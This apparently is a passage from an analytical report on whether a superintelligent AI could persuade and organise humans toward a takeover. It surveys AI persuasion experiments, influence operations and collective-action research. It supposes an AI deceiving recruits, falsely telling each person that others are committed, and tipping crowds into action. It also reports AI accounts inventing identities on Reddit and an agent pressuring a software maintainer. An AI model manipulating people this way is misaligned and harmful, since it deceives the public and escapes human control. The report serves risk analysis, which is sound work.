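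The AI shifted participants' views even though, according to the publisher's summary on Nature Asia, they knew it would try to persuade them. David Rand, a senior author of both the election experiments and the 19-model study, said in AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026) that the models persuade people "by providing many factual claims that support their side".

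Older research makes AI look less persuasive. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven studies with 17,422 participants and found practically no difference between AI and human persuaders. The average gap was 0.02 standard deviations, though results varied a lot between studies. This conflicts with the newer results less than it seems to. The search for studies ended in May 2025, and seven of the 12 comparisons used a single message instead of a conversation. Five of those seven used messages of under 200 words from GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, which gave the AI little chance to persuade by saying a lot.

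### Talking people into conspiracy theories

An AI seeking recruits might need them to believe something false. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. An AI then argued either for or against it.

When a version of GPT-4o with its safeguards removed argued for a conspiracy theory, participants' belief in it rose by 13.6 points, and when it argued against the theory, belief fell by 12.1 points. The ordinary version had almost exactly the same effect. One participant began 49% confident that the government was spreading chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour. By the end of the conversation, the participant was 99% confident and was writing about the need to stand up to those in power. A second AI then corrected the false claims,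 and the participant's confidence dropped to 10%.

That participant was an extreme case, but corrections generally worked well. In the experiment with the altered model, they brought average belief to about six points below where it had started. An AI that relies on false claims would therefore have to keep its followers away from corrections, or at least reach those followers before the corrections do. These corrections were more effective than most in ordinary life because they came immediately and from an AI that told people it had misled them.

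Telling GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments cut its success at promoting conspiracy theories by about two-thirds but left it about as good at arguing against them. It could still mislead people a little by presenting selected facts without context. Among newer models, GPT-5.2 mostly refused to promote the theories and often argued against them. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 usually complied and raised belief by 16 to 23 points. Refusals like GPT-5.2's could stop a person from misusing a model, but they would not help much against a superintelligence that had its own reasons to deceive people.

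The most important result for groups is what people were willing to say in public. In the last experiment, Costello and colleagues had participants write a mock social media post and say how likely they would be to share it. Among people who talked to Claude or Grok, the share who would post in favour of the theory rose by less than nine points, and neither increase was statistically significant. Gemini had no detectable effect on posting. Arguing against the theories cut the share who would post in favour by about 24 points. People seem fairly cautious about publicly endorsing a strange new belief, which would be a problem for an AI whose recruits have to find one another and bring in their friends.

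### Getting people to act

Most of these experiments measured only opinions. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues tested whether AI could also get people to act. The study used 14,779 British adults and real petitions on subjects such as nuclear weapons, child poverty and the treatment of pigs. Participants talked with an AI for about seven minutes. Anyone who wanted to sign then had to enter their name and email address on a separate page and agree to receive updates from the campaign.

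The AI increased the share of participants who actually signed the petition by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and by 19.7 in another. In the experiment where participants could give away part of a bonus, it also raised the average donation to the organisation behind the petition by eight pence. These are large effects for seven minutes of conversation.

The researchers found no sign that the approaches that changed opinions most also produced the most signatures. Across 15 combinations of AI model and type of conversation, the correlation was 0.05, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relation. Across eight persuasion strategies in the second experiment, it was 0.18. Giving people facts about the issue was among the best ways to change their opinions but the worst of the eight strategies at getting signatures. It still added 16.2 points, compared with 21.2 for having people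 plan exactly when and how they would act and 23.7 for letting the AI mix all the strategies.

These correlations compare strategies rather than people, so they don't show that someone who changed their mind was no more likely to sign. With only 15 and eight data points, the analyses could also have missed a moderate correlation. All eight strategies produced broadly similar numbers of signatures, which makes any pattern harder to find. But the researchers found another difference that points the same way. The changes in opinion came mostly from people who had not supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from existing supporters.

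Political scientists distinguish persuasion in this narrower sense, changing minds, from mobilisation, getting people who already agree to act. A recruiter mostly needs mobilisation, so an AI could skip the hard work of converting opponents and go straight to sympathisers who haven't acted yet. Plenty of people in Britain already disliked child poverty before an AI mentioned it, but a project that the AI invented would start with no supporters, so it would have to persuade people before it could mobilise them. It might avoid this problem by attaching its project to a cause that people already care about.

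It also means that nobody can convert the 13 points from the policy conversations into a rate of recruitment. The AI's advantage there came largely from providing a lot of information, which was the least effective way to get signatures. Of these experiments, only the Save the Children one directly compared AI with professionals on behaviour. The AI kept its lead in that experiment, although participants were deciding what to do with £1 they had just been given.

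These experiments asked people for at most a small gift, a signature or a few minutes of clicking to raise money for a charity. Each participant did this alone, at a screen, during a survey they were paid to take. Signing a petition came closest to a joint effort, since one signature achieves very little, but the signers never had to meet, divide up work or wait for one another. The researchers measured individual opinions and small individual acts, but did not test whether people persuaded by an AI could do even a short job together.

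## How much of that effect appears outside experiments?

Everyone in those experiments had agreed to talk with an AI about whatever the researchers chose. Outside experiments, an AI trying to change someone's mind has to wait for the subject to come up, or raise it and risk the person leaving.

### Eight weeks with a covert chatbot

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, the Yale political scientist Kalla (2026) measured how much difference this makes by randomly assigning 3,160 people to three groups. One group used a custom-built chatbot for eight weeks. Whenever a certain economic policy came up naturally, the chatbot argued against the user's view without revealing that it was trying to persuade them. The other two groups used an ordinary chatbot, and one of them then had a single conversation with an AI that openly tried to change their minds.

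Eight weeks of covert argument shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the one open conversation shifted them by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, the shifts were 1 and 21 percentage points. If answers on a 0–100 scale have a standard deviation of 25 points, the two effects would be about 0.9 and 9 points. The open conversation was therefore about as persuasive as those in survey experiments, so the small covert effect doesn't suggest that these participants were unusually hard to persuade.

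The covert chatbot probably had few chances to argue, since most people don't spend much time discussing economic policy with a chatbot. Kalla points out that a chatbot can't force its users into an openly persuasive conversation. Even when the policy came up, the chatbot had to make its case while helping with the user's request, which left little room for the many facts that persuaded people in the laboratory.

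The experiment can't separate the effect of few chances from the effect of secrecy, because the open conversation differed in both. The open conversation also came last, so its effect had less time to fade. If that effect faded as much as the laboratory effects did over ten months, only about 0.05 standard deviations would remain, though the covert effect would presumably fade too.

The true covert effect may be zero. If the groups were equal in size, with about 1,050 people each, a simple comparison would have a margin of error of about 0.085 standard deviations, though adjusting for people's earlier answers would narrow it. Even without that adjustment, the top of the range is about 0.12, only a third of the effect of the open conversation.

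A one-point shift could still decide a close election, since among 100 million users it would mean a million people giving a different answer. It would be much less useful to an AI that needed people to build things, because they would have to turn up for work.

### The 2026 midterms

Candidates in the US midterm elections of November 3, 2026 had a strong incentive to use AI persuasion if it worked. According to CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway the US midterm elections*, sponsors spent more than $187 million promoting nearly 300 AI-generated ads, compared with about $50,000 in 2024. Republicans sponsored most of these ads and lost badly. Tadepalli takes this as evidence that AI persuasion has had little effect in the real world.

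Published sources support his spending figures. The $187 million comes from the Wesleyan Media Project, a research group that tracks political advertising. His estimate that Republicans did about 90% of the spending is close to the 88% that International Business Times UK's *$137M AI Ad Deluge Hits US Midterms* (2026) gives for ads up to October 11. The total is probably too low because the group counts only the ads it finds through news reports, disclaimers and its own tracking, as the project's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) explains.

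But most of this money went on ads quite different from what the experiments tested. In Salon's *We've tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads* (2026), the Wesleyan researchers describe ads ranging from deepfakes (realistic fake videos of real people) to ordinary footage with small enhancements. One ad showed a fake Anthony Fauci running around a state fair with a huge syringe. A video like this can't answer a viewer's objections or supply 37 factual claims, so its failure to persuade would be weak evidence about a chatbot that can.

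The election results are also weak evidence. Tadepalli argues that if AI ads had changed many minds, Republicans should have done better than their polls, but he reports that polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. This makes a huge pro-Republican effect unlikely. It doesn't rule out a small one, because polls miss by several points for many reasons and nobody knows how Republicans would have done without the ads. The ads may also have backfired. CNA cites *New York Times* reporting that voters could have seen them as manipulative, since many altered real footage or showed scenes too absurd to believe.

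New York University's Center for Technology Policy suggests that AI ads are probably better at mobilising voters or raising money than at changing which candidate people prefer, according to UA.News' *US identifies 220 political ads created partly with AI* (2026).

If AI campaigning changed hardly any votes in 2026, it did about as well as human campaigning usually does. In *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (2018), Joshua Kalla and David Broockman reviewed 49 field experiments on campaign contact, such as canvassing, calls and mail. Their best estimate of the average effect of this contact on which candidate Americans choose in a general election was zero. They found exceptions, including contact long before election day, but the effects of that early contact faded.

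Some campaigns also used chatbots, which are much closer to what researchers tested in the laboratory. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* reports that the campaign of Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in West Virginia, texted 23,000 people, and about 400 of them (1.7%) had a back-and-forth conversation with the chatbot. Vector Political, a firm that trains such chatbots, says that 3 million texts led to more than 35,000 conversations, or about 1.2%.

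Tadepalli writes that 10–20% of the people who replied to the 1.7% campaign stayed in the conversation for an hour or more. The figure actually comes from Marty Santalucia, a partner at Vector, who was describing his own firm's conversations and has an interest in making them sound good. An hour of texting may also include long gaps in which the voter does something else.

Still, a few of these conversations seem to have become surprisingly personal. Santalucia told CBS News about a woman who knew she was texting with a "digital assistant". After 30 to 45 minutes, she began describing how she came to terms with her parents' racism, and said she had never told anyone before. Confiding in the chatbot doesn't mean she changed her vote, but someone who confides in an AI may well listen to it later.

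### From a million texts to 36 people

A rough calculation shows how quickly the numbers shrink, but it is only an illustration because it combines figures from different countries and kinds of conversation.

| Stage | Assumed share | People left |
|---|---|---|
| Receive a text | | 1,000,000 |
| Reply | 1.7% | 17,000 |
| Stay for at least an hour | 15% | 2,550 |
| Change sides | 1 in 10 | 255 |
| Remain changed after ten months | about 1 in 7 (14%) | about 36 |

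The reply rate is from Parsi's campaign, and 15% is the middle of Santalucia's range. The share who change sides comes from the election experiments. David Rand told AFP that roughly one in ten respondents in Canada and Poland switched their voting intention (Free Malaysia Today, *Studies show AI chatbots can influence voters*, 2025). The last step uses the fading of the AI's effect on policy opinions as if it were a share of people.

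Small changes to these assumptions change the estimate a lot. Only about one in 25 Americans switched in Rand's experiments, and using that rate leaves about 15 people instead of 36. But requiring an hour of conversation is probably too strict, since the laboratory conversations that changed minds took 6 to 14 minutes. Counting everyone who replies leaves about 240 people.

To win 10,000 lasting converts, an AI would need to send about 280 million texts under the original assumptions, or roughly 40 million under the more generous ones. A superintelligence could certainly write that many, but it would need phone companies to deliver them, and it would eventually run out of new people to contact.

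The cost of reaching people also limits how much a campaign saves by using AI, even though the conversation itself costs almost nothing. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning. At these prices, 10,000 persuaded voters would cost $480,000 to $750,000, which isn't much for a campaign or a criminal with stolen money. But no one has estimated what it would cost to persuade somebody to give up their job.

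### Influence operations

Governments that run covert propaganda have fewer scruples than most campaigns, and they have had several years to try AI. OpenAI publishes reports on the influence operations it discovers were using ChatGPT. Tadepalli says that the first report, in 2024, covered five operations and placed none above category 2 on the Breakout Scale, a six-level measure of how far an influence operation has spread. Many were getting no replies from anyone else, so they had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts.

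Influence campaigns with little effect were still common in 2026. In June, OpenAI described two campaigns linked to China. One posted comments and comic strips blaming AI data centres for high electricity bills, and the other produced cartoons attacking US tariffs. OpenAI said they had little or no effect, according to HNGN's *China-linked accounts used ChatGPT to inflame U.S. tech debates, OpenAI says* (2026). CNA reports that before the midterms, the analysis firm Graphika found three groups of China-linked accounts on X that got most of their attention from within their own circles.

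At least one such operation has had some effect, although Tadepalli, writing in November 2026, called them "hilariously ineffective". On October 8, 2026, OpenAI reported a Russian operation that it placed in category 5, the first it had rated that high. CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation attempt* describes a front organisation called the Social Research Center, which aimed to damage Ukraine's reputation in Latin America. Its local employees interviewed experts and wrote reports in good faith, apparently without knowing who they were working for. OpenAI found evidence that the campaign had led politicians in several countries to comment publicly. Il Tempo's *Intelligenza artificiale, allarme propaganda* (2026) reports that, according to OpenAI, the operation in one case added to public tensions between Ukraine and Poland.

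This is the clearest known success for an influence operation that used ChatGPT, but it owed little to AI's skill with words. According to Il Tempo, the operators mainly used ChatGPT to write internal reports. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026) reports that the deceived staff seem to have produced most of the original content. People working ordinary jobs gave the front its credibility. OpenAI's rating measures how far the material spread, not how many people changed their minds.

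OpenAI reported an Iranian operation on the same day. The operators invented seven journalists and placed nearly 100 articles in about a dozen small and medium-sized outlets. They also generated batches of political comments for social media, but Business Today's *OpenAI bans Russian and Iranian accounts over AI powered fake news campaigns* reports little evidence that these attracted much engagement. The articles did better because editors had accepted them, which gave them the outlets' readers and some of their credibility.

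The operators' own records don't reliably show how well their campaigns worked. CNA reports that the Russian group asked ChatGPT to find incidents the group could take credit for, even if it had played no part in them. Internal reports also exaggerated the campaigns' success through misleading calculations. An AI that hired people to spread its message might also have trouble getting honest reports from them.

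### The Reddit experiment

Researchers at the University of Zurich produced the best evidence that an AI can change minds in an ordinary setting. They used r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Posters can award a "delta" to a reply that changes or seriously challenges their view. According to The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*, the team's AI accounts posted 1,783 comments over about four months and received 137 deltas, or one for every 13 comments. Linch reports that this put the AI at the 98th percentile of the forum's users.

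The people the researchers were studying had not agreed to take part and didn't know they were arguing with a machine. Linch lists some of the identities the AI invented, including a rape victim, a trauma counsellor specialising in abuse and a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. The researchers' summary, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), cites warnings that malicious actors could use AI to deceive people and manipulate public opinion, although their own study also deceived people. They abandoned the study after a backlash.

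*How Far Did They Go?* (2026) has since examined the persuasive tactics in the AI's messages. The tactics matter because an AI that can invent a life story to suit each argument has an advantage over honest commenters. We therefore can't tell from the 137 deltas how well the AI would have done by honest argument alone. Linch thinks the deception makes the study a more realistic guide to dangerous uses of AI, and this seems right.

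The setting still helped the AI enormously. Posters on r/ChangeMyView ask strangers to argue with them and promise to read the answers with an open mind. Awarding a delta takes almost no effort, and it doesn't show whether the poster still held the new view a month later. The AI accounts on Reddit and Kalla's chatbot both hid what they were doing, but the Reddit accounts seem to have been much more persuasive, though a delta and a survey answer aren't directly comparable. The most likely reason for the difference is that the Reddit users wanted an argument.

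Fake identities can also fail to sway someone who has something to protect. In tests that the UK AI Security Institute ran in July 2026, an AI agent used fake identities to pressure the maintainer of a software project, but the maintainer refused.

### Why is the effect so much smaller?

Simon calls persuasiveness the "easy" part and thinks getting someone's attention is harder. The evidence from text messages fits this well, since more than 98% of the people Parsi's campaign contacted never had a conversation that could persuade them. A smarter chatbot might write a better opening line, but it can't persuade people who delete the message without reading it.

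Distrust probably matters as well. Tadepalli suggests that study participants trust the AI by default, and that people who volunteer may not hold their opinions strongly. Social media users don't extend that trust to an unknown account. Voters also hear from the other side, while in most experiments nobody argues against the AI. James Talarico, a Democrat whom an AI-generated ad depicted defacing a Bible, ended his own ads with the line "Made by humans, not A.I." and won his Senate race in Texas.

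These explanations don't show that AI has reached its limit, because campaigns may have used it badly. The founder of Convos.ai, which supplies chatbots to campaigns, told CBS News that its chatbots can discuss only material the campaign has provided. This is a sensible way to avoid embarrassing a candidate, but it limits the chatbots' ability to offer the large number of facts that made AI so persuasive in the laboratory.

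Linch makes a similar point about research. OpenAI had contractors rate arguments that GPT-4o wrote in the style of r/ChangeMyView, and the model scored at about the 78th percentile of human writers, well below its apparent result on the real forum. The two figures measure different things, so the gap may have little to do with how hard OpenAI tried. But it does suggest that a cautious laboratory test can underestimate how persuasive a model would be when allowed to lie.

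Successful persuasion may also be hard to detect. OpenAI can catch only operations that use its own models, and people who have changed their minds rarely know exactly why. Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist at the National University of Singapore, told CNA that some attempts to influence the midterms might have gone unnoticed, and that targets have an incentive to keep quiet. Small effects could escape notice for these reasons, but larger ones are less likely to, because an AI that had won over millions of voters, or even a few thousand full-time followers, would be difficult to miss.

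The most serious reply is that hundreds of millions of people already consult AI assistants. They choose to do so, which means the AI already has their attention, and many of them trust it. An experiment in *Science Advances*, described in UNN's *AI can influence public opinion even if its bias is known*, shows how an assistant might influence them. About 2,500 people used AI to help them write about subjects such as the death penalty and fracking. The researchers had given the AI a bias, and the participants' own opinions moved towards it.

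Kalla's field experiment is the best available test of whether this happens in daily life, and it found very little effect. The two results are compatible, because everyone in the writing experiment had to write about the subject on which the AI was biased. An assistant probably has the most influence on questions that people bring to it. A biased answer could matter a great deal to someone asking whether to take a job or which charity to give their savings to, but an assistant has almost no chance to influence someone who wants help with a spreadsheet. A superintelligence could wait for the right question or find ways to prompt it, which Kalla's chatbot wasn't designed to do.

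Linch, with moderate uncertainty, gives more weight to the apparent lack of real-world effects than to the experiments. This seems right for AI that approaches strangers. The case is weaker for assistants that people already trust, because the only long field experiment on them covered one economic policy.

### Do warnings help?

If distrust protects people, warning them should make AI less persuasive. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) tested this and found that a general warning gave people some protection. Participants first reported their beliefs about a topic and their trust in AI. Some then read the warning, and in one of the studies another group also learned the specific motives of the AI they were about to talk to. Everyone then exchanged at least three rounds of messages with an AI that tried to change their minds.

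*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found that AI also became less persuasive when people learned that it was trying to persuade them. Before the conversation, some participants saw a card that disclosed this and showed the chatbot's exact instructions. The researchers used 60 British policy positions on which AI had been especially persuasive in the earlier 19-model study. That choice made an effect easier to detect, but disclosure may make less difference on subjects where AI is less persuasive.

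Telling people that AI wrote a message doesn't seem to make it less persuasive. A study of 1,601 Americans in *PNAS Nexus* compared policy messages labelled as written by AI, labelled as written by a human expert, or not labelled at all. Support for the policies rose by nearly 10 points on average, with no meaningful difference between the labels, according to Qazinform's *AI warning labels do not work*. More than 90% of the people who saw a label believed it, so they may not have minded getting a good argument from a machine. Learning that the machine has been told to persuade them gives people a better reason to be careful.

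Researchers warned participants in the writing experiment, before or after the task, that the AI was biased, but "nothing helped", according to Mor Naaman of Cornell University, one of the researchers, as UNN reports. People may find it easier to resist an AI that argues with them than one that helps them write, because the help doesn't feel like an attempt to persuade. An AI with hidden aims probably wouldn't disclose them, so its users would have to rely on general warnings or on someone else discovering those aims.

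## Why do people who agree still fail to act together?

An AI that overcame people's distrust would still have to get them to act together, and groups often fail to do things that all their members want done. Economists, sociologists and political scientists have studied this problem since at least the 1960s, and several of the causes they found have little to do with what people think of the project.

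### Free riders

The economist Mancur Olson gave the best-known explanation in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). He pointed out that people who share an interest won't necessarily organise to pursue it. Many social scientists had assumed they would, just as one person pursues a private interest. If wheat farmers campaign successfully for a higher price, every wheat farmer gets it, including those who did nothing. One farmer's help makes almost no difference to the result but might take him a week of work, so he can sensibly leave the campaign to others even if he badly wants the higher price.

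People who agree can still fail to act together because each person gains by leaving the work to others, even though everyone would gain if all contributed. This is called a collective action problem, and a person who enjoys the result without contributing is called a free rider.

Olson expected small groups to act together more easily, because one member may gain enough from a shared benefit to be willing to provide it alone. He thought large groups usually needed compulsion or some benefit that only contributors receive. American farm organisations, for example, offered their members insurance, so some members may have cared more about the insurance than about the price of wheat.

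Experimenters study free riding with the public goods game. In a common version, four players each get 20 tokens and privately decide how many to put into a shared project. Each token contributed pays 0.4 tokens to every player, including its contributor. The contributor therefore loses 0.6 tokens, while the group as a whole receives 1.6, a net gain of 0.6.

Suppose four players have 20 tokens each, and every token they contribute to a shared project becomes 1.6 tokens, split equally among all four. If everyone contributes everything, each player ends with 32 tokens. But if three players do this and the fourth keeps all his tokens, he ends with 44 and they end with 24. Convincing him that the project is worthwhile wouldn't change his decision, because he already knows it is. The temptation to keep tokens also grows with the size of the group. If the 1.6 tokens were split among 10,000 players,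 a contributor would get back only 0.00016 for each token.

Real people are more generous at first than this reasoning predicts. They often start by contributing around half their tokens, but contributions fall as the rounds go on. In *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments* (Fehr and Gächter, 1999), groups of four played ten rounds of the ordinary game and ten rounds in which players could also punish one another. Most players were contributing little or nothing by the end of the ordinary game.

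Players could punish someone by paying some of their own earnings to reduce that person's. A purely selfish person wouldn't do this for no material benefit, but many players did. They punished free riders heavily, and the further someone fell below the group's standard, the more the others punished them. When the same four people stayed together, contributions rose to nearly the maximum.

Without punishment, contributions can decline even when few people are completely selfish. *Social Preferences, Beliefs, and the Dynamics of Free Riding* (Fischbacher and Gächter, 2009) found that many people will contribute if others do, but want to contribute a little less than the others. If everyone contributes 90% of the previous round's average, a group that starts at 10 tokens each will be below 4 by the tenth round, even though nobody is refusing to help.

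An AI could try to persuade people to contribute out of duty or affection for the group, and some would. Olson's argument is weakest for these people because it relies on members mostly weighing what they personally gain and lose. But they would still see others doing less, and the AI would have to keep them from cutting back in response, as most players do in public goods experiments.

### Communities that do cooperate

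The political scientist Elinor Ostrom thought other theorists had become too pessimistic. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), she described communities that had shared pastures, forests and irrigation water for generations without ruining them. In the Swiss village of Törbel, a rule from 1517 let villagers send only as many cows to the summer pasture as they could feed through the winter, and neighbours could check compliance by counting cows.

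Ostrom compared lasting arrangements with ones that had failed or were fragile, and found eight conditions that the lasting ones mostly shared:

- Everyone knows who has the right to use the resource and where its boundaries are.
- The rules suit local conditions, and people's duties are in proportion to their benefits.
- Most people who live under the rules can help change them.
- The people who check for cheating are members themselves or answer to the members.
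- Penalties start small and become heavier for repeat offenders.
- Members have a cheap, quick way to settle disputes.
- The government lets them make their own rules.
- Large systems consist of smaller groups, each of which handles its own affairs.

The conditions on checking and penalties fit well with the punishment experiments, in which players also watched and punished one another. None of the eight conditions requires unusual devotion to a cause. *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management* (Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás, 2010) examined 91 later studies and found fairly good support for the list.

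Ostrom's cases involved between 50 and 15,000 people, so the 10,000 builders in the earlier example are not too many to cooperate. But the farmers and fishers she studied depended on a shared resource for their income, and many expected their children to depend on it too. They also had years to find out which rules worked. An AI would have to create similar conditions among strangers or find a substitute, such as the pay and contracts that organisations use.

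Letting members change the rules would be particularly awkward for a manipulator, because the members might also decide to stop building the facility.

### Waiting for the others

Some people would gladly take part but stay at home because they don't want to be the only ones who turn up. This is called an assurance problem, and people who have it are willing to act only if they expect enough others to act too. Expecting a large turnout makes them more willing to help, though it may make free riders less willing.

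The standard example is the stag hunt, which comes from a story by the philosopher Jean-Jacques Rousseau. A group of hunters can catch a stag only if everyone stays at their post, but any one of them can leave and catch a hare alone. The payoffs might be as follows, in days of food for one hunter:

| That hunter's choice | All the others hunt the stag | At least one other leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Hunt the stag | 5 | 0 |
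| Catch a hare | 2 | 2 |

Nobody here can gain by free riding, since a hunter who expects the others to stay does best by staying too. But each hunter should stay only if the chance that all the others will stay is above 40%, because 0.4 × 5 = 2. With two hunters, each has to be only a little over 40% sure of the other. If the hunters choose independently, each has to be about 90% sure of each of the others in a group of ten, and about 99% sure in a group of 100.

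Persuasion is much more promising here than in the public goods game. The AI only has to convince each hunter that the others will come, not persuade anyone to make a sacrifice. It could even falsely tell each hunter that the rest have already promised. If they all believed it, they would all come, and their expectations of each other would prove correct. This seems to be a weakness in the sceptic's argument.

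Persuading people privately may not get them to act together, because each person can still doubt what the others have been told. Suppose Ana and Ben will each join a risky protest only if the other does. An AI privately tells each that the other is willing. Ana now knows that Ben would come if he expected her to, but she doesn't know whether he has heard that she is willing. If he hasn't, he will stay at home, so perhaps she should too. The AI can tell her that Ben has heard, but then she may wonder whether Ben knows she has been told this.

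Ana and Ben lack common knowledge, because neither can be sure what the other knows. In *Rational Ritual* (2001), the political scientist Michael Chwe argued that public ceremonies help people coordinate by creating common knowledge. Everyone at a ceremony hears the message and sees the others hearing it. Chwe also found that companies selling products that people want more when others have them, such as computers, tended to pay more per viewer to advertise on popular television shows. This makes sense if the companies were paying partly for viewers to know that many others were watching.

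Few people consciously work through these layers of knowledge, and hearing "everyone's coming" from a trusted friend is often enough to get them to join in. Still, private conversations are a poor way to create common knowledge, and the takeover scenario usually involves millions of them. An AI could address everyone publicly instead, but its opponents would hear it too.

People may also misjudge how many others agree with them. The economist Timur Kuran used the term "preference falsification" for misrepresenting one's wants under social pressure. In *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995), he argued that a government can look secure while most people privately want it gone, because each sees only the others' apparent support. When a few people speak out, others find it safer to do the same, and the government may fall with little warning even if hardly anyone's private opinion has changed.

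*Protests as Strategic Games* (Cantoni, Yang and colleagues, 2019) measured this kind of concealment among students in Hong Kong. When asked directly, about 22% of the students said they supported violence in pursuit of Hong Kong's political rights. Other students saw this statement in a list and reported only how many statements they agreed with, so nobody could tell which ones. By comparing their totals with those of students whose list left the statement out, the researchers estimated that about 39% supported violence. The same method found no significant concealment of support for Hong Kong's independence, which about 47% expressed openly. People seem to hide the opinions they think will get them into trouble, and those are probably the ones a manipulator would most want to know.

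### A crowd of 100

Small differences between groups can decide whether people act. The sociologist Mark Granovetter used a riot as an example in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978). Each person has a threshold, the number of others who must already be taking part before that person joins. A person with a threshold of 0 will start a riot alone, while someone with a threshold of 50 waits for 50 others.

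Suppose 100 people are in a square, and each has a threshold, the number of others who must be rioting before they join in. The thresholds are 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window. This brings in the person with threshold 1, then the two of them bring in the person with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 are rioting.

If someone whose threshold is 2 replaces the person whose threshold is 1, the first person still breaks a window, but everyone else is waiting for at least two rioters, so the riot ends with one. The two crowds are almost identical, but a newspaper would probably describe one as a mob of radicals and the other as decent citizens watching a lone troublemaker.

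The general rule is short. If r(t) is the share of the crowd taking part at time t, and F(x) is the share of people whose threshold is x or lower, then

r(t + 1) = F(r(t))

The crowd stops growing when the share of people rioting, r, equals F(r), the share whose thresholds are at or below r. Granovetter also tried thresholds that followed a bell curve with an average of 25. About six people rioted when the standard deviation was slightly below 12.2, and almost everyone did when it was slightly above. Someone who knew only the average opinion in the crowd could not have predicted either result.

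In this model, a manipulator may need to persuade very few people. In the crowd that stalled at one rioter, the AI only needs to persuade any one other person to riot whatever the others do. Once there are two rioters, those with a threshold of 2 join, and the rest follow.

Real crowds would have more gaps between thresholds than this. Granovetter imagined crowds of 100 drawn at random from a city in which every threshold from 0% to 99% is equally common. About half of these crowds would end with one rioter or none. By the same model, the whole crowd would join less than 3% of the time. But if a dozen outsiders who would riot regardless joined the crowd, everyone would join about 97% of the time. For a crowd of 10,000, about 130 outsiders would have the same effect.

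This small push has a very large effect because these crowds are already close to a tipping point, and it doesn't require knowing anyone's exact threshold. If nobody in a crowd of 100 had a threshold below 20, a dozen outsiders would not get anyone to join.

### Two experiments in Hong Kong

Granovetter's model assumes that people become more willing to act as more people join. Cantoni and colleagues tested this before Hong Kong's annual democracy march on July 1, 2016. A week earlier, they asked students at one university whether they planned to march and what percentage of the other students surveyed they thought planned to. The day before the march, the researchers told a random two-thirds of the students the true figure, 17%. Two weeks after the march, they asked the students whether they had gone.

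After getting the information, students who had underestimated how many others would march expected more of them to, and those who had overestimated expected fewer. But the information made the first group less likely to march themselves and the second group more likely.

| Student's earlier guess | Marched without the information | Marched after receiving it |
|---|---|---|
| Below 17% | 3.5% | 1.4% |
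| Above 17% | 0.9% | 7.3% |

Some students seem to have stayed home because they heard that more people planned to attend the march. They may have felt they weren't needed. The students also thought a larger march was more likely to bring a violent crackdown, and some may have wanted to prove their commitment by attending a small one.

These results are tentative. The fall among students who had guessed too low was significant only at the 10% level. The percentages imply that 37 of the 1,234 students marched, including only one of the 113 who had guessed too high and didn't get the information. If four of those 113 had marched, the increase among students who had guessed too high would have been less than four points instead of more than six. Still, both groups moved in the direction that free riding predicts, and students trying to please the researchers are unlikely to have produced such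 a surprising effect.

Cantoni and colleagues don't think that expecting a large crowd makes people stay home from every protest. The Hong Kong march was part of a long movement that the government at the time mostly tolerated, so someone could skip a year without losing the cause. They think expecting a large crowd is more likely to draw people out when a single protest will either bring down a dictator or end with the movement crushed. An AI that told everyone "thousands are coming" would need to know which kind of protest it was dealing with, because the same message could increase turnout or reduce it.

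A later experiment at the same university tested what makes people keep attending protests. In *Persistent Political Engagement*, Bursztyn, Cantoni and colleagues (2021) offered some students HK$350, about US$45, to collect information on the crowd's size at the 2017 march. The researchers paid for this information, but students had to attend the march to collect it. Other students got a similar offer to report on crowding in the metro. This comparison showed that receiving money didn't by itself make people more political.

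The researchers also varied how many of a student's classmates got the offer to go to the march. They divided the 849 students into 98 groups, mostly by subject and year. In some groups almost nobody got the offer, while in others half or three-quarters did.

The offer raised attendance in 2017 by about ten percentage points, regardless of the share of classmates who received it. In 2018 there was no payment, and the offer's lasting effect depended on that share. Where three-quarters of a group had received the offer, those students were about eight points more likely to march than others in the same group. Where half had received it, the difference was about three points. Students who had been almost alone in receiving it were no more likely to march than the others, and possibly less likely.

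New friendships probably explain much of the lasting attendance. Students in the groups with many offers reported more new or closer friendships with politically active people, and they were better at carrying out their plans to march. In the groups where three-quarters had received the offer, more than 40% of the students with an offer who planned to march in 2018 did so. The researchers found no convincing evidence that changes in political opinion explained the lasting attendance, but their estimates were too imprecise to rule this out.

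Other people's attendance discouraged students in one experiment and encouraged them in the other. Bursztyn and colleagues suggest that this is because strangers and friends have different effects. Each student's presence is less necessary when a thousand more strangers attend, but having three friends there makes the day more enjoyable and easier to arrange.

If that is right, an AI that recruited people one at a time would get the least promising recruits, like the student who went to the march without any classmates and didn't return. The AI might do better by recruiting whole groups of friends, even if it persuaded each person less thoroughly.

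### Could an AI find the tipping point?

Asking people what they would do is a poor way to measure thresholds. In the 2016 experiment, 17% of the students said they would march or probably would, but only 3% did. One possible reason is that a well-known bookseller, whom the mainland authorities had detained, withdrew from leading the march that morning because he feared for his safety. If his withdrawal changed people's thresholds, even a perfect measurement from the day before would have been out of date.

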